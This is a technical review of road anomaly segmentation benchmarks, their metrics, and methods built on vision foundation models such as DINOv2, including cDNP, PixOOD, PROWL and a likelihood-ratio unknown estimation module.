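# Vision foundation models and open-vocabulary methods on road anomaly benchmarks

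## What do road anomaly benchmarks test, and what do pretrained models bring to them?

Road anomaly segmentation is the task of marking the pixels in a car's camera image that belong to objects the car's perception software has no class for. That software usually includes a semantic segmenter, a neural network that assigns each pixel one class from a fixed list. Since about 2023, researchers have used foundation models for this task, networks pretrained on very large, broad datasets and reused for many purposes. Whether any object still counts as unknown for such a model depends partly on how the benchmarks define "unknown".

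In driving research, the class list almost always comes from Cityscapes, a collection of European street images that Marius Cordts and colleagues introduced in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016). The 19 classes are road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, sky, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. *Semantic Scene Segmentation for Robotics* (2024) reports that the dataset has 2,975 finely annotated images for training.

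A sheep is not one of the 19 classes an ordinary segmenter can choose from. The segmenter's last step, the softmax, turns 19 raw outputs into 19 probabilities that add up to one, which leaves no room for "none of these". The sheep's pixels therefore go to whichever class fits best, sometimes with high confidence. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a tiger that a strong segmenter of the time labels "person".

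An anomaly method has to add a second output. In *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) write it as a function s that gives each pixel a score, which is higher when the pixel is more likely to belong to an unknown object. The method doesn't need to name the object. The simplest s is one minus the highest class probability. This is a weak baseline, which Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) measured at 15.7 out of 100 on small road obstacles in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*.

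### The test sets

The five most important datasets use photographs found on the web and photographs of obstacles that researchers placed on real roads.

| Dataset | Test images | Typical unknown objects | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoadAnomaly (2019) | 60 | animals, rocks, lost tyres, bins, construction equipment | web |
| RoadAnomaly21 (2021) | 100 | mostly animals, also unusual vehicles, cones, tents | web |
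| RoadObstacle21 (2021) | 327 | stuffed toys, sleighs, tree stumps | staged |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown (2021) | 1,043 | lost cargo and other small objects | staged |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found (2019) | 275, plus 100 for validation | the same kinds of object | staged |

Krzysztof Lis and colleagues collected RoadAnomaly for *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019). Chan and colleagues revised it into RoadAnomaly21 by removing poor images, correcting labels and adding 68 new photographs. The two sets overlap, so a good result on one only weakly confirms a good result on the other. Of the 100 images in RoadAnomaly21, 59 show only animals as anomalies, 23 only vehicles (rickshaws, jet skis, carriages), 7 both, and 11 something else.

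Staged benchmarks go back to *Lost and Found* (2016), for which Peter Pinggera and colleagues recorded 112 stereo video sequences with 37 types of obstacle, using the same camera setup as Cityscapes. The obstacles included children and bicycles, which are Cityscapes classes, so a segmenter that correctly recognised a child would lose points for not calling it unknown. Two groups fixed this separately. Blum and colleagues created Fishyscapes Lost and Found by dropping those sequences, thinning out the repetitive frames and relabelling the whole image rather than just the road. Chan and colleagues filtered the original test split into LostAndFound-NoKnown and kept the evaluation on the road. LostAndFound-NoKnown has 1,043 images but is less varied than that number suggests, because many are near-identical frames from the same video, and a single sequence can contribute 18 of them.

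For RoadObstacle21, Chan and colleagues placed 31 types of object on roads in Switzerland and Germany, and they ignore everything outside the drivable area. The track is defined to cover any obstacle, known or unknown, but all the objects they chose fall outside the Cityscapes classes.

Papers report different sizes for RoadObstacle21. Its makers list 327 test images, a separate group of 85 taken at night or in extreme weather, and 30 with public labels so that entrants can check their code. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark that adds outlines and boxes for individual objects, uses 412 test images, which is the 327 plus the 85. *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection* (Ilyas, Freeman and Rottmann, 2024) gives 447, which is probably an error because no combination of the three groups adds up to it (all three total 442).

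These datasets also mix unknown objects with unfamiliar scenes, and an unfamiliar road surface can trigger an alarm when no unknown object is nearby. Chan and colleagues split their RoadObstacle21 results by scene, and the strongest method of 2021 scored 98.6 on gravel but 43.2 on wet road reflecting the sun. A model pretrained on varied photographs might gain many points by coping better with unusual roads, which would be useful in a car but is different from detecting unknown objects. This problem affects LostAndFound-NoKnown least, since its images look much like those in Cityscapes. It affects RoadAnomaly a lot, and Shoeb and colleagues leave that dataset out of their survey because its camera viewpoints differ so much from those in Cityscapes.

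### What the scores measure

Most results use pixel average precision (AP). A method flags every pixel whose anomaly score is above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that lie on unknown objects, and recall is the share of unknown-object pixels that are flagged. Pixel AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies, usually on a scale of 0 to 100.

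Random scores would give a pixel AP equal to the percentage of pixels that belong to unknown objects. Based on the pixel shares that Chan and colleagues report, that is about 14 on RoadAnomaly21 and about 0.3 on RoadObstacle21. A pixel AP of 30 is therefore poor on RoadAnomaly21 but about a hundred times chance on RoadObstacle21. Pixel AP also pools the pixels of all images, so larger objects count for more. The largest object in RoadAnomaly21 covers 883,319 pixels and the smallest covers 122, so the largest has about seven thousand times the weight.

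FPR95 is meant to reflect safety. It is the share of normal pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unknown-object pixels. Even a value of 2% can mean many false alarms. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) gives the size of a RoadObstacle21 frame as 1920 by 1080 pixels, or about 2.07 million in all. On average, 39.08% of the frame is clear road, 0.12% is obstacle, and the rest is not scored. At an FPR95 of 2%, a method would falsely flag roughly 16,200 road pixels and correctly flag some 2,360 obstacle pixels. The false alarms outnumber the true detections by almost seven to one and cover the area of about eight average obstacles.

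On RoadAnomaly21, where unknown objects fill nearly 14% of the image, the same 2% FPR95 would mean eight correct pixels for every false one. An FPR95 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the dataset. It is also an average over the whole set, so the false pixels may all be in a few difficult frames. The threshold comes from the test labels, which a car on the road does not have.

Component F1 counts regions instead of pixels. A component is a connected patch of pixels with the same label. For each real component, take all the predicted components that touch it and divide the area they share with it by the combined area, leaving out any pixels that correctly cover a neighbouring unknown object. (Without that correction, one prediction spread over two adjacent sheep would count as a bad match for each.) The component counts as found if the ratio exceeds a threshold τ. A predicted component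 counts as a false alarm if the share of its pixels on real unknown objects is τ or less. Then

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP),

where TP is the number of components found, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. The final score averages F1 over eleven values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75.

Maximised entropy, the strongest method of 2021, shows that a method can have a high pixel AP and still miss many obstacles. It retrains a segmenter so that its predictions are as uncertain as possible on objects from another dataset. On RoadObstacle21 it reached a pixel AP of 85.1, but at τ = 0.5 it found only 211 of the 388 obstacles and raised 158 false alarms, for an F1 of 55.7.

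Component F1 can undercount detections of small obstacles. The benchmark's default procedure turns a score map into regions and deletes those smaller than 50 pixels on the obstacle track, or 500 on the anomaly track. The smallest labelled obstacle has 18 pixels, so the procedure would delete even a perfect detection of it. The rules let entrants avoid this by submitting their own regions.

Box AP measures object detection, where the output is a list of rectangles with confidence values. A box is correct if its overlap with the true box, measured as shared area divided by combined area, reaches a threshold. Nekrasov and colleagues average the area under the precision-recall curve over ten thresholds, from 50% to 95%. Small position errors lower the score more for small objects. If a 20 by 20 pixel box is 4 pixels too far to the right, the overlap falls to 67%, which is a miss at six of the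 ten thresholds. Box AP and pixel AP scores are not comparable, even when the numbers are the same.

Researchers also report mIoU, the mean overlap between predicted and true regions over the 19 classes, because none of the scores above measures how well the segmenter still labels those classes. They normally compute it on the Cityscapes validation images.

### The models

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million captioned images. Each encoder outputs a vector, and training moves an image's vector closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch. A user can then build a classifier from class names alone by encoding the image and phrases such as "a photo of a bus" and "a photo of a truck", then picking the phrase whose vector is closest in direction to the image's. CLIP learned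 to compare whole images with whole captions, so using it on individual pixels takes extra work. It also has no built-in way to indicate that an image matches none of the names.

DINOv2, from Meta in 2023, learned from images alone, with neither captions nor labels. Its training uses two copies of a network. One copy, the student, sees crops of an image with some patches masked, and learns to reproduce what the other copy, the teacher, computes from a different view of the same image. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The result is a backbone that outputs a feature vector for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels, and patches showing similar things tend to get similar vectors. That suggests an obvious anomaly test: look for patches unlike anything in the driving data. Patch size limits it. At full resolution an average RoadObstacle21 obstacle covers about eleven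 patches, and the smallest less than a tenth of one. (Meta released a successor, DINOv3, in 2025.)

Segment Anything, also from Meta in 2023, takes a prompt (a point, a box or a rough outline) and returns a mask of the region at that location, along with an estimate of the mask's quality. Given a point on a sheep or a bus, it segments the object but doesn't name it or indicate whether it is unusual. An anomaly detection method that uses Segment Anything therefore needs another component to choose where to place the prompts.

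Mask2Former, from 2022, is a segmentation architecture rather than a foundation model, but so many recent anomaly methods build on it that Shoeb and colleagues give them their own category. Instead of classifying each pixel separately, it produces a fixed set of pairs, each with a soft mask m over the image and a probability distribution p over the classes plus "no object". The score of class c at a pixel is the sum over all pairs of p(c) times the value of m at that pixel. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores need not add up to one. If no mask assigns a pixel to a known class, the scores for all 19 known classes can stay near zero, which is a usable signal that the pixel belongs to none of them.

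### Three senses of "unknown"

An object can be missing from the class list, from the driving images used for training, or from the data used for pretraining. It can easily be missing from one of these and present in another. Before foundation models, people could treat the three cases as roughly the same.

Cityscapes annotators labeled caravans, for example, but Cordts and colleagues excluded the class from the standard evaluation because it was too rare. A caravan can therefore appear in a training image even though the segmenter has no class for it. Training ignores its pixels, but the network still processes them. Sheep are also off the class list and presumably absent from German city streets, but they surely appear in hundreds of millions of captioned web images.

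The benchmarks guarantee only that the object is outside the class list. Chan and colleagues aim to include only objects that cannot be seen in Cityscapes at all, but their annotators judge objects by whether they fit one of the 19 class definitions. Chan and colleagues also let entrants train on extra data with objects outside those classes, as do Nekrasov and colleagues. No rule prevents a method from training on pasted-in animals and then detecting a cow, which resembles what it trained on. As for pretraining data, the benchmarks of 2019 and 2021 predate most of the models that people now run on them.

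*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the narrow sense of "unknown" for CLIP, defining an unknown sample as one that belongs to none of the classes the user has named, whatever CLIP saw in pretraining. This definition is sensible for engineering, because a car should brake for a sheep whether or not its backbone has seen sheep before. But a high score under this definition doesn't show how well a model detects objects that were also absent from its pretraining data.

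Ilyas and colleagues ask whether the problem has been "explained away by that amount of training data". If it has, a pretrained model should find unknown objects of every kind and size, with a tolerable rate of false alarms and without being shown examples of what to look for. Alternatively, pretraining may make objects such as sheep easy to detect, while failures concentrate among objects that are tiny, that resemble a known class or that nobody thought to name, or in deciding which of the many things a model recognises count as unusual.

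Averages alone cannot show whether pretraining solves the problem or moves it. The 2021 results broken down by object are a better starting point. On RoadAnomaly21, maximised entropy had a pixel AP of 92.2 on images with only animals, 79.0 on those with only vehicles and 51.6 on the remaining kinds, though the last figure rests on 11 images. If pretraining solves the problem, gaps like these should close as the average rises, whereas if it moves the problem, the average can rise a lot without any improvement on vehicles.

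## Can frozen pretrained features reveal unknown objects without any examples of them?

One way to find unknown objects with a pretrained backbone is to run it on the driving images used for training, store the vectors it produces for the known classes, and flag any patch in a new image whose vector is far from all the stored ones. This method doesn't require guessing what the unknown objects will look like.

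*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sorts anomaly methods by whether the segmentation model stays frozen and whether training uses stand-in outliers, which are objects from other datasets that represent unknown ones. None of the methods below use stand-in outliers, but some train more of the model than their descriptions suggest. "Without any examples" applies only to building the detector, since the backbone's pretraining data may well include the unknown objects, such as sheep.

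### A nearest-neighbour score by hand

As an invented example, suppose a backbone describes each patch with two numbers instead of several hundred. Three stored road patches lie at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), and three stored car patches lie at (6, 5), (7, 5) and (6, 6). The score of a new patch is its average distance to the three nearest stored points.

| New patch | Position | Three smallest distances | Score |
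| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary road | (2, 2) | 1.00, 1.00, 1.41 | 1.14 |
| sheep | (4, 6) | 2.00, 2.24, 3.16 | 2.47 |
| caravan | (7, 6) | 1.00, 1.00, 1.41 | 1.14 |
| car with its roof down | (9, 7) | 2.83, 3.16, 3.61 | 3.20 |

A threshold of 2 catches the sheep. It misses the caravan, whose features fall among those of the cars, and it raises a false alarm on the convertible, a car unlike the stored ones. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any value that catches the caravan also flags the road.

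Storing one convertible, at (9, 6), only lowers the new car's score to 2.33, because one neighbour is now at distance 1 but the next two are still far away. If the score used one neighbour instead of three, it would be 1. The number of neighbours therefore determines how many similar examples a rare but normal object needs before it is scored as normal.

### Dense nearest neighbours

*Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) applied this kind of score to driving scenes in a method called combined Deep Neighbor Proximity (cDNP). Nearest-neighbour detection already worked well in factory inspection, where every image shows the same product in the same light. Street scenes vary much more, and an earlier nearest-neighbour method that Blum and colleagues tested on Fishyscapes did worse than most baselines.

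cDNP works as follows:

1. Train a segmenter on Cityscapes in the ordinary way, starting from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
2. Run the encoder over the training images and keep 100,000 patch vectors. With 16-pixel patches at full resolution, Cityscapes has about 24 million to choose from, so this is less than half a percent. Selecting them class by class keeps road and sky from crowding out bicycles.
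3. For each patch of a new image, measure the Euclidean distance to the stored vectors and average the three smallest.
4. Enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image and add a confidence score computed from the segmenter's 19 raw outputs, which is high when no class gets much support. Both parts are first scaled to the same range.

To see what each part contributes, Galesso and colleagues repeated the test with four encoders. These are the pixel AP values on RoadAnomaly:

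| Encoder | Confidence only | Distance only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 28.6 | 27.8 | 33.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 40.0 | 40.9 | 46.7 |
| MiT-B2 (attention and convolution) | 69.6 | 72.6 | 77.9 |
| ViT-S (attention) | 56.4 | 79.5 | 79.8 |

The distance score is nearly useless on ResNet features but strong on vision transformer (ViT) features. Segmentation quality doesn't explain the difference, since the ConvNeXt segmenter reaches an mIoU of 81 on Cityscapes and the ViT-S segmenter only 72.

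The choice of vector from the transformer also matters. In an attention layer, each patch produces a query, a key and a value, and the match between one patch's query and another's key determines how much information passes between them. cDNP stores the keys of the last layer. On a larger transformer, ViT-B, the keys gave a pixel AP of 85.4, while the layer's ordinary output gave 71.6. A plausible reason is that attention compares patches using their queries and keys, so training shapes these vectors for comparison. Galesso and colleagues believe this but concede that it is hard to prove.

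Galesso and colleagues have better evidence for the role of attention heads. A transformer layer splits its vector into groups of numbers, called heads, each with its own attention pattern. When they retrained ViT-S with one head instead of six and kept the vector length at 384, pixel AP fell from 80 to 45. Splitting ConvNeXt's last features into three separately computed groups raised its score from 31 to 44. Nearest-neighbour search tends to get worse with long vectors because the nearest and farthest stored points end up at similar distances, and the grouping seems to reduce that problem.

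cDNP is often listed beside methods that use frozen foundation models, but its encoder has learned the known classes from Cityscapes labels. Galesso and colleagues also tried a ViT-B that had never seen those labels. It came from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Distance alone then reached 67.8, or about 18 points less than the same score on the Cityscapes-trained encoder. So general pretraining was enough to beat every convolutional encoder in the study, but training on the known classes still made a large difference. One likely reason is that the labels teach the encoder to ignore differences within a class, such as the colour of a car, that would otherwise add to the distance.

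The full method, with ViT-B, scored 85.6 on RoadAnomaly, with an FPR95 of 9.8, and 88.9 on RoadAnomaly21. It scored 72.7 on RoadObstacle21, where an image patch containing a small box also contains some of the asphalt around it.

### PixOOD

*PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2024) uses a completely frozen backbone, the large version of DINOv2, which describes each patch with 1,024 numbers. Two small components on top of it learn from Cityscapes labels: a set of representatives for each class and a two-layer classifier.

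The representatives replace the stored library. K-means, the usual algorithm for summarising many points by a few, minimises the squared distance from each point to its nearest representative. Squaring gives stray points a strong pull, and some representatives end up sitting on a single oddity. Vojíř and colleagues minimise a different quantity, which they call condensation:

L = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₖ w(k, i) · [ d(xᵢ, cₖ) / βₖ + log βₖ ]

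Here xᵢ is one of the N patch vectors of a class, cₖ is a representative, d is the distance between them, and βₖ is a learned width. A representative in a sparse region can have a large width and so cover a larger area, while the log βₖ term stops the widths from growing without limit. The weight w(k, i) divides each patch among the representatives in proportion to exp(−d/τ).

The temperature τ starts high and falls during training. If a patch lies at distances 2 and 4 from two representatives, a τ of 2.0 splits its assignment between them 73 to 27, and a τ of 0.5 splits it 98 to 2. The softer assignments early in training let representatives move around before they settle. Any representative that attracts too little data restarts at a random patch. On a toy dataset with 50 representatives and some stray points, a softened K-means left 9 representatives in useful positions, and the full procedure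 left 32.

PixOOD allows up to 1,000 representatives per class. For each class, it then reduces a patch to a point z with two coordinates, the classifier's raw output for that class and the distance to the class's nearest representative. This makes the joint distribution manageable to estimate. Estimating it over all 1,024 feature values would take far more data than anyone has for the rarer classes.

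The decision rule comes from an earlier method for whole images, which Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues (2023) described in *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation*. It fits a normal distribution to the points of the known class and represents everything else by a second normal distribution, centred at zero and very wide. The ratio

r(z) = p(z | known) / p(z | unknown)

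is low where the wide distribution fits better. Suppose a user is willing to reject a share ε of known-class patches by mistake. If both distributions are right, no rule with that error rate lets fewer unknown patches through than a threshold on r. The wide distribution is an assumption about unknown objects, though a much weaker one than a training set of pasted-in animals.

PixOOD converts the ratio into a score of 1 − ε, where ε is the fraction of known-class training data that a threshold at the patch's level would reject. For a patch with a score of 0.99, that fraction is 1%. Most anomaly scores lack such a clear meaning. But the calibration uses training images, so it may not hold on a wet or unfamiliar road.

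### Unknown, or just not road?

PixOOD scored a pixel AP of 88.9 with an FPR95 of 0.30 on RoadObstacle21, and 85.1 with an FPR95 of 4.46 on LostAndFound-NoKnown. On an average RoadObstacle21 frame, an FPR95 of 0.30 means about one false pixel for every correct one, which is good for this test. On RoadAnomaly21, which has larger objects, the same paper reports a pixel AP of only 68.9 and an FPR95 of 54.3. This pattern is strange because cDNP does much better on the large objects than on the small ones.

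A longer journal version by Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025), also titled *PixOOD*, makes the reason clear. For the two obstacle tests, PixOOD compared patches only with road and sidewalk. A car or a pedestrian on the road would therefore also have received a high anomaly score, but neither test set includes known objects among its obstacles. With all 19 known classes in use, the results look different:

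| What PixOOD treats as normal | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound-NoKnown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| road and sidewalk only | not reported | 88.9 | 85.1 |
| all 19 classes, calibrated one by one | 73.0 | 74.7 | 51.8 |
| all 19 classes, calibrated together | 86.0 | 82.6 | 64.2 |

The row for road and sidewalk measures whether the surface ahead is clear, which is useful in a car. It is much weaker evidence about whether DINOv2 features separate unknown objects from known ones. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, scores on that harder task are at least 21 points lower.

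Much of that loss arises at the borders between classes. When PixOOD calibrates each class separately, it picks the most likely class for a patch and then measures how typical the patch is of that class. A patch at the edge of the road may be assigned to the wrong class, look untypical of it, and trigger a false alarm. The version in the table's last row avoids picking a class by using the highest classifier output and the nearest representative of any class. It also calibrates over all training pixels together, which favours classes that fill a lot of the image, such as road and buildings. This probably causes more false alarms on rare classes like trains, but these barely affect an average over pixels.

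The journal version also measures what the separate ingredients are worth. These figures average RoadAnomaly, Fishyscapes Lost and Found and RoadObstacle21, all restricted to the road:

| Version | Mean pixel AP | Mean FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| classifier confidence alone | 73.9 | 6.9 |
| distance to the nearest representative alone | 81.1 | 5.7 |
| full method, one average vector per class | 88.1 | 3.5 |
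| full method, 200 representatives per class | 94.1 | 1.8 |
| full method, 1,000 representatives per class | 94.8 | 1.6 |

The full method, which combines distance with a classifier, does better with a single average vector than distance alone does with 1,000 representatives per class. Combining and calibrating the two signals matters more here than storing many representatives of each class. The classifier learns from labels which differences between patches matter, and the distance picks up patches on which the classifier is confidently wrong.

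Vojíř and colleagues also tried to isolate the contribution of DINOv2. They replaced the segmentation network in DaCUP, their older road-anomaly detector, with frozen DINOv2 and the PixOOD classifier. DaCUP flags patches it cannot reconstruct from their surroundings. Pixel AP on RoadObstacle21 rose from 81.5 to 86.1. On LostAndFound-NoKnown it fell slightly, from 81.4 to 79.5, but FPR95 improved from 7.4 to 3.4. The main benefit of the stronger features was fewer false alarms. They tested only one older method this way, so the sizes of these changes may not carry over to others.

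Small objects remain awkward for a frozen backbone with 14-pixel patches. PixOOD interpolates the feature map to seven times its resolution before scoring, which raises the mean pixel AP in this set of tests from 92.1 to 94.8. Processing an image of about 2000 by 1000 pixels then takes 4.7 seconds instead of 1.2. A car at 50 km/h covers about 65 metres in that time. (In their code repository, Vojíř and colleagues record a bug fix of October 2024 that improved the results, so early copies of the paper may show lower numbers.)

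### A handful of prototypes

PixOOD needs many hours of training on a data-centre graphics card, even though its backbone stays frozen. *Finding Dino* (Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2024) introduces PROWL, a method that aims to avoid training on driving data. PROWL takes roughly 5 to 20 labelled examples of each known class and encodes them with the small version of DINOv2. It averages the patch vectors inside each example's outline and stores the result as a prototype. For a new image, it compares every patch with every prototype by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. PROWL gives each patch the class of its most similar prototype, or marks the patch as unknown if that similarity is low.

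PROWL reached a pixel AP of 46.0 and an FPR95 of 26.6 on the animals and vehicles of its RoadAnomaly test. On RoadObstacle, its pixel AP was 11.1 and its FPR95 was 47.0.

Several design choices may contribute to these weak results. PROWL stores 380 vectors, 20 for each of 19 classes, whereas cDNP stores 100,000. Averaging over a whole car blends wheels, windows and paint into a vector that may match none of them well. PixOOD's score fell by nearly seven points with one average per class, which is consistent with this. Galesso and colleagues also found that cosine similarity did about five points worse than Euclidean distance on their features.

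PROWL then rescales the similarities to run from 0 to 1, apparently using the minimum and maximum of each image. If so, the patch with the lowest similarity in every image gets the top anomaly score, even when the road is empty.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues greatly improved PROWL's scores by adding object outlines from CutLER, a segmenter that learned to find foreground objects in ImageNet photographs without labels. If most pixels inside an outline look unknown, PROWL flags the whole outline. Pixel AP rose to 75.3 on RoadAnomaly and 73.5 on RoadObstacle, and FPR95 fell to 1.8 and 5.6. Most of the performance on small obstacles therefore came from knowing which pixels form an object, while similarity to known classes determined which objects to report. PROWL misses any object that CutLER fails to outline, even if its features are very different from those of known classes.

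The RoadAnomaly score is hard to compare with others. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues describe their test data as RoadAnomaly21, but the 79.78 they list for cDNP on that dataset is the value Galesso and colleagues report for ViT-S on the older RoadAnomaly.

### Clustering without a memory

*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) uses no stored features. It uses InternImage, a large convolutional backbone, with a decoder fine-tuned on Cityscapes. "Training-free" means that the method involves no further training for anomaly detection.

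For each image, K-means divides the backbone's features into five clusters. A pixel counts as uncertain if the decoder's highest raw output there is below 1.5. If more than 30% of a cluster's pixels are uncertain, the whole cluster becomes an unknown region. The method uses five clusters because most images were observed to contain four or five active classes, which leaves a cluster for something unexpected.

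The larger of two InternImage models reached a pixel AP of 50.0 on RoadAnomaly, with an FPR95 of 61.6. In the same table, Nayal and colleagues list cDNP with an AP of 85.6 and an FPR95 of 9.8. Both methods use an encoder trained on Cityscapes and neither uses stand-in outliers, so the gap of about 35 points in AP needs explanation.

One reason the clustering method may miss unknown objects is that it has no memory of known features. cDNP measures how far a patch lies from known features, while clustering only groups the patches within one image. Even if an unknown object forms its own cluster, the method ignores it when the decoder is confident about that region.

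Forcing an image into five clusters also creates errors. For example, a sheep of 2,000 pixels, all of them uncertain, might share a cluster with 6,000 pixels of grass. If 5% of the grass pixels are uncertain, the uncertain share of the cluster is 29%, and the method misses the whole sheep. If 10% of the grass pixels are uncertain, the share rises to 33%, and the method flags all the grass along with the sheep. Small objects are at particular risk because K-means can often reduce within-cluster variance more by splitting a large, varied background than by giving a few patches their own cluster.

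The binary output may also hurt the scores. Each cluster is labeled either unknown or not, whereas pixel AP and FPR95 favor methods that rank pixels by a graded score. If the binary map misses more than 5% of the unknown pixels, finding 95% of them requires flagging every pixel, so a high FPR95 is almost unavoidable if Nayal and colleagues scored the final map directly. They themselves suspect that the features of known and unknown regions overlap in complex scenes.

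Clustering may not be the main cause of the gap, however. InternImage is convolutional, and in the experiments of Galesso and colleagues the convolutional encoders did badly even with a full library of stored features. ConvNeXt-T reached 46.7 with cDNP's complete score, close to the 50.0 here. This is only weak evidence, because InternImage is a much larger model with a different kind of convolution, but a good part of the gap could come from the type of feature.

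The two studies differ in architecture, pretraining, memory, confidence score and form of output. The thresholds also complicate the comparison, because Nayal and colleagues chose the 30% limit for its balance of recall and false positives, and measuring recall requires images with labelled unknown objects. Running cDNP's distance score on InternImage features, and the five-cluster rule on transformer keys, would separate these effects. Until then, the 50.0 is weak evidence against pretrained features in general.

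### Unfamiliar scenery

Distance scores detect anything unlike the stored images, including many things that are not unknown objects. The false alarms in the PixOOD papers include mountains, a convertible with an open roof and a distant view of a city. These detections are correct by the method's own criterion, since nothing similar appears in Cityscapes. The journal version states that PixOOD does not treat all cars as normal just because it has seen some cars. The benchmarks label all cars as normal, so the convertible counts as an error.

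Results on Indian streets depend heavily on which part of the image is scored. The ISSU benchmark lets researchers build a detector from either Indian or Cityscapes images and then test it on Indian streets. On the road surface, PixOOD's frozen DINOv2 features transferred between continents with little loss. In its road-and-sidewalk version, PixOOD scored 93.1 there when Vojíř and colleagues built it from Indian images and 92.3 when they built it from Cityscapes. RbA, a competing method trained with stand-in outliers, dropped from 95.8 to 76.1 with the same change.

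The result reverses over the whole image, where PixOOD with all classes calibrated together fell from 50.5 to 26.6, while RbA still achieved 56.4. DINOv2 probably produces similar features for asphalt everywhere, whereas its features for shopfronts, vehicles and roadside clutter in India are far from those of anything in German streets.

A trained model might capture the known features more accurately than a list of stored points. *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (Galesso and colleagues, 2024) trains a small diffusion model on these features. The model learns to turn noisy features back into typical ones, and thereby learns where typical features lie. Nayal and colleagues list it at 89.1 on RoadAnomaly, 3.5 points above cDNP. On ADE-OoD, a test set with 150 known classes and both indoor and outdoor scenes, they list it at 63.0, only 0.6 points above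 cDNP. When the known classes cover that much of the visual world, an unknown object has many more chances to resemble one of them.

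## Do pretrained backbones still need stand-in outliers?

Many of the strongest entries on the road benchmarks also train on stand-in outliers. These are usually objects cut out of COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with outlined objects, and pasted into Cityscapes images. This step might be unnecessary if a pretrained backbone already represents most of the visual world.

Shoeb and colleagues tested this by attaching a standard decoder to a DINOv2 encoder and training it to segment Cityscapes, reaching an mIoU of 83%. They compared three anomaly scores. Max-logit flags pixels where the largest of the 19 raw class outputs, called logits, is low. Softmax entropy measures how evenly the 19 class probabilities are spread. Maximised entropy, the 2021 method, is softmax entropy computed after outlier training, here on COCO objects.

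| Score | COCO objects in training | RoadObstacle21: pixel AP / FPR95 | LostAndFound-NoKnown: pixel AP / FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| max-logit | no | 42.7 / 4.3 | 60.2 / 12.9 |
| softmax entropy | no | 42.7 / 4.3 | 36.9 / 14.9 |
| maximised entropy | yes | 81.5 / 1.0 | 85.4 / 1.2 |

The survey lists a pixel AP of 42.73 on RoadObstacle21 for both untrained scores. One of these entries may be a copying error, since the two scores are 23 points apart on the other dataset. Even if one is wrong, the other entry is still almost 39 points below the version trained on COCO objects.

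Entropy improves so much because, without outlier training, it is high both on unknown objects and at blurry borders, such as between road and sidewalk, where the segmenter gives two known classes similar probabilities. Outlier training makes entropy high specifically on unknown objects. It also lowered mIoU by about 2 points.

DINOv2 helped maximised entropy less than one might expect. The DINOv2 version scored 81.5 on RoadObstacle21, below the 85.1 of the 2021 version, which used an older network. On LostAndFound-NoKnown the DINOv2 version scored higher, 85.4 against 77.9. The 2021 version also had a post-processing step that removes false alarms, so the two differ in more than the backbone.

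This experiment shows that simple confidence scores on DINOv2 features are not enough, but stand-in outliers may still be unnecessary. PixOOD reached 88.9 on RoadObstacle21 without them, though it compared patches only with road and sidewalk.

### The unknown estimation module

Outlier training normally changes the segmenter itself, which is why mIoU falls. That is a bad trade for a car, which meets known objects far more often than unknown ones. Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024), in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, avoid it by putting everything learned from outliers into a separate network, the unknown estimation module (UEM). (This is Nazir Nayal, not the Laith Nayal of the clustering method above.)

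Training has two stages:

1. Freeze DINOv2 and train a decoder and a classification head on Cityscapes. This gives an ordinary 19-class segmenter.
2. Freeze the whole segmenter. Paste COCO objects into the Cityscapes images and train only UEM, a three-layer network that reads the backbone's features and ends in two outputs, one for "unknown" and one for "known".

UEM adds 788,000 weights to a segmenter that has 101 million. The segmenter's weights don't change in the second stage, so its mIoU stays the same.

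The anomaly score starts from a likelihood ratio,

LR(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x),

where x is a pixel, p_out is how likely its features are under a distribution of unknown objects, and p_in how likely they are under the known classes. A model of the known classes alone can fail badly. Earlier work on whole images found that a density model trained on one dataset sometimes gives higher likelihoods to images from another. A ratio instead compares two explanations of the same pixel.

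UEM's "unknown" output supplies p_out. For p_in, Nayal, Shoeb and Güney multiply two estimates, UEM's "known" output q_in and the segmenter's likelihood for its best-matching class, max p_k. Multiplying them assumes that the two are independent. This can only be approximately true, because both depend on the same DINOv2 features. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a sum:

log LR = log p_out − log q_in − log(max p_k).

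If the segmenter models each class as a density, the logarithm of that density is the class logit F_k. The score then becomes

s = log p_out − log q_in − max F_k.

The score is high when UEM finds the pixel foreign and no known class has much support.

The derivation is less rigorous for an ordinary softmax classifier, where log p_k equals F_k minus a normalising term, log Σ exp(F_j), with the sum taken over all classes. (The paper prints this term with a plus sign.) Nayal, Shoeb and Güney drop the term because it doesn't affect which class is largest. But it differs from pixel to pixel, so dropping it can change the pixel ranking, on which pixel AP depends.

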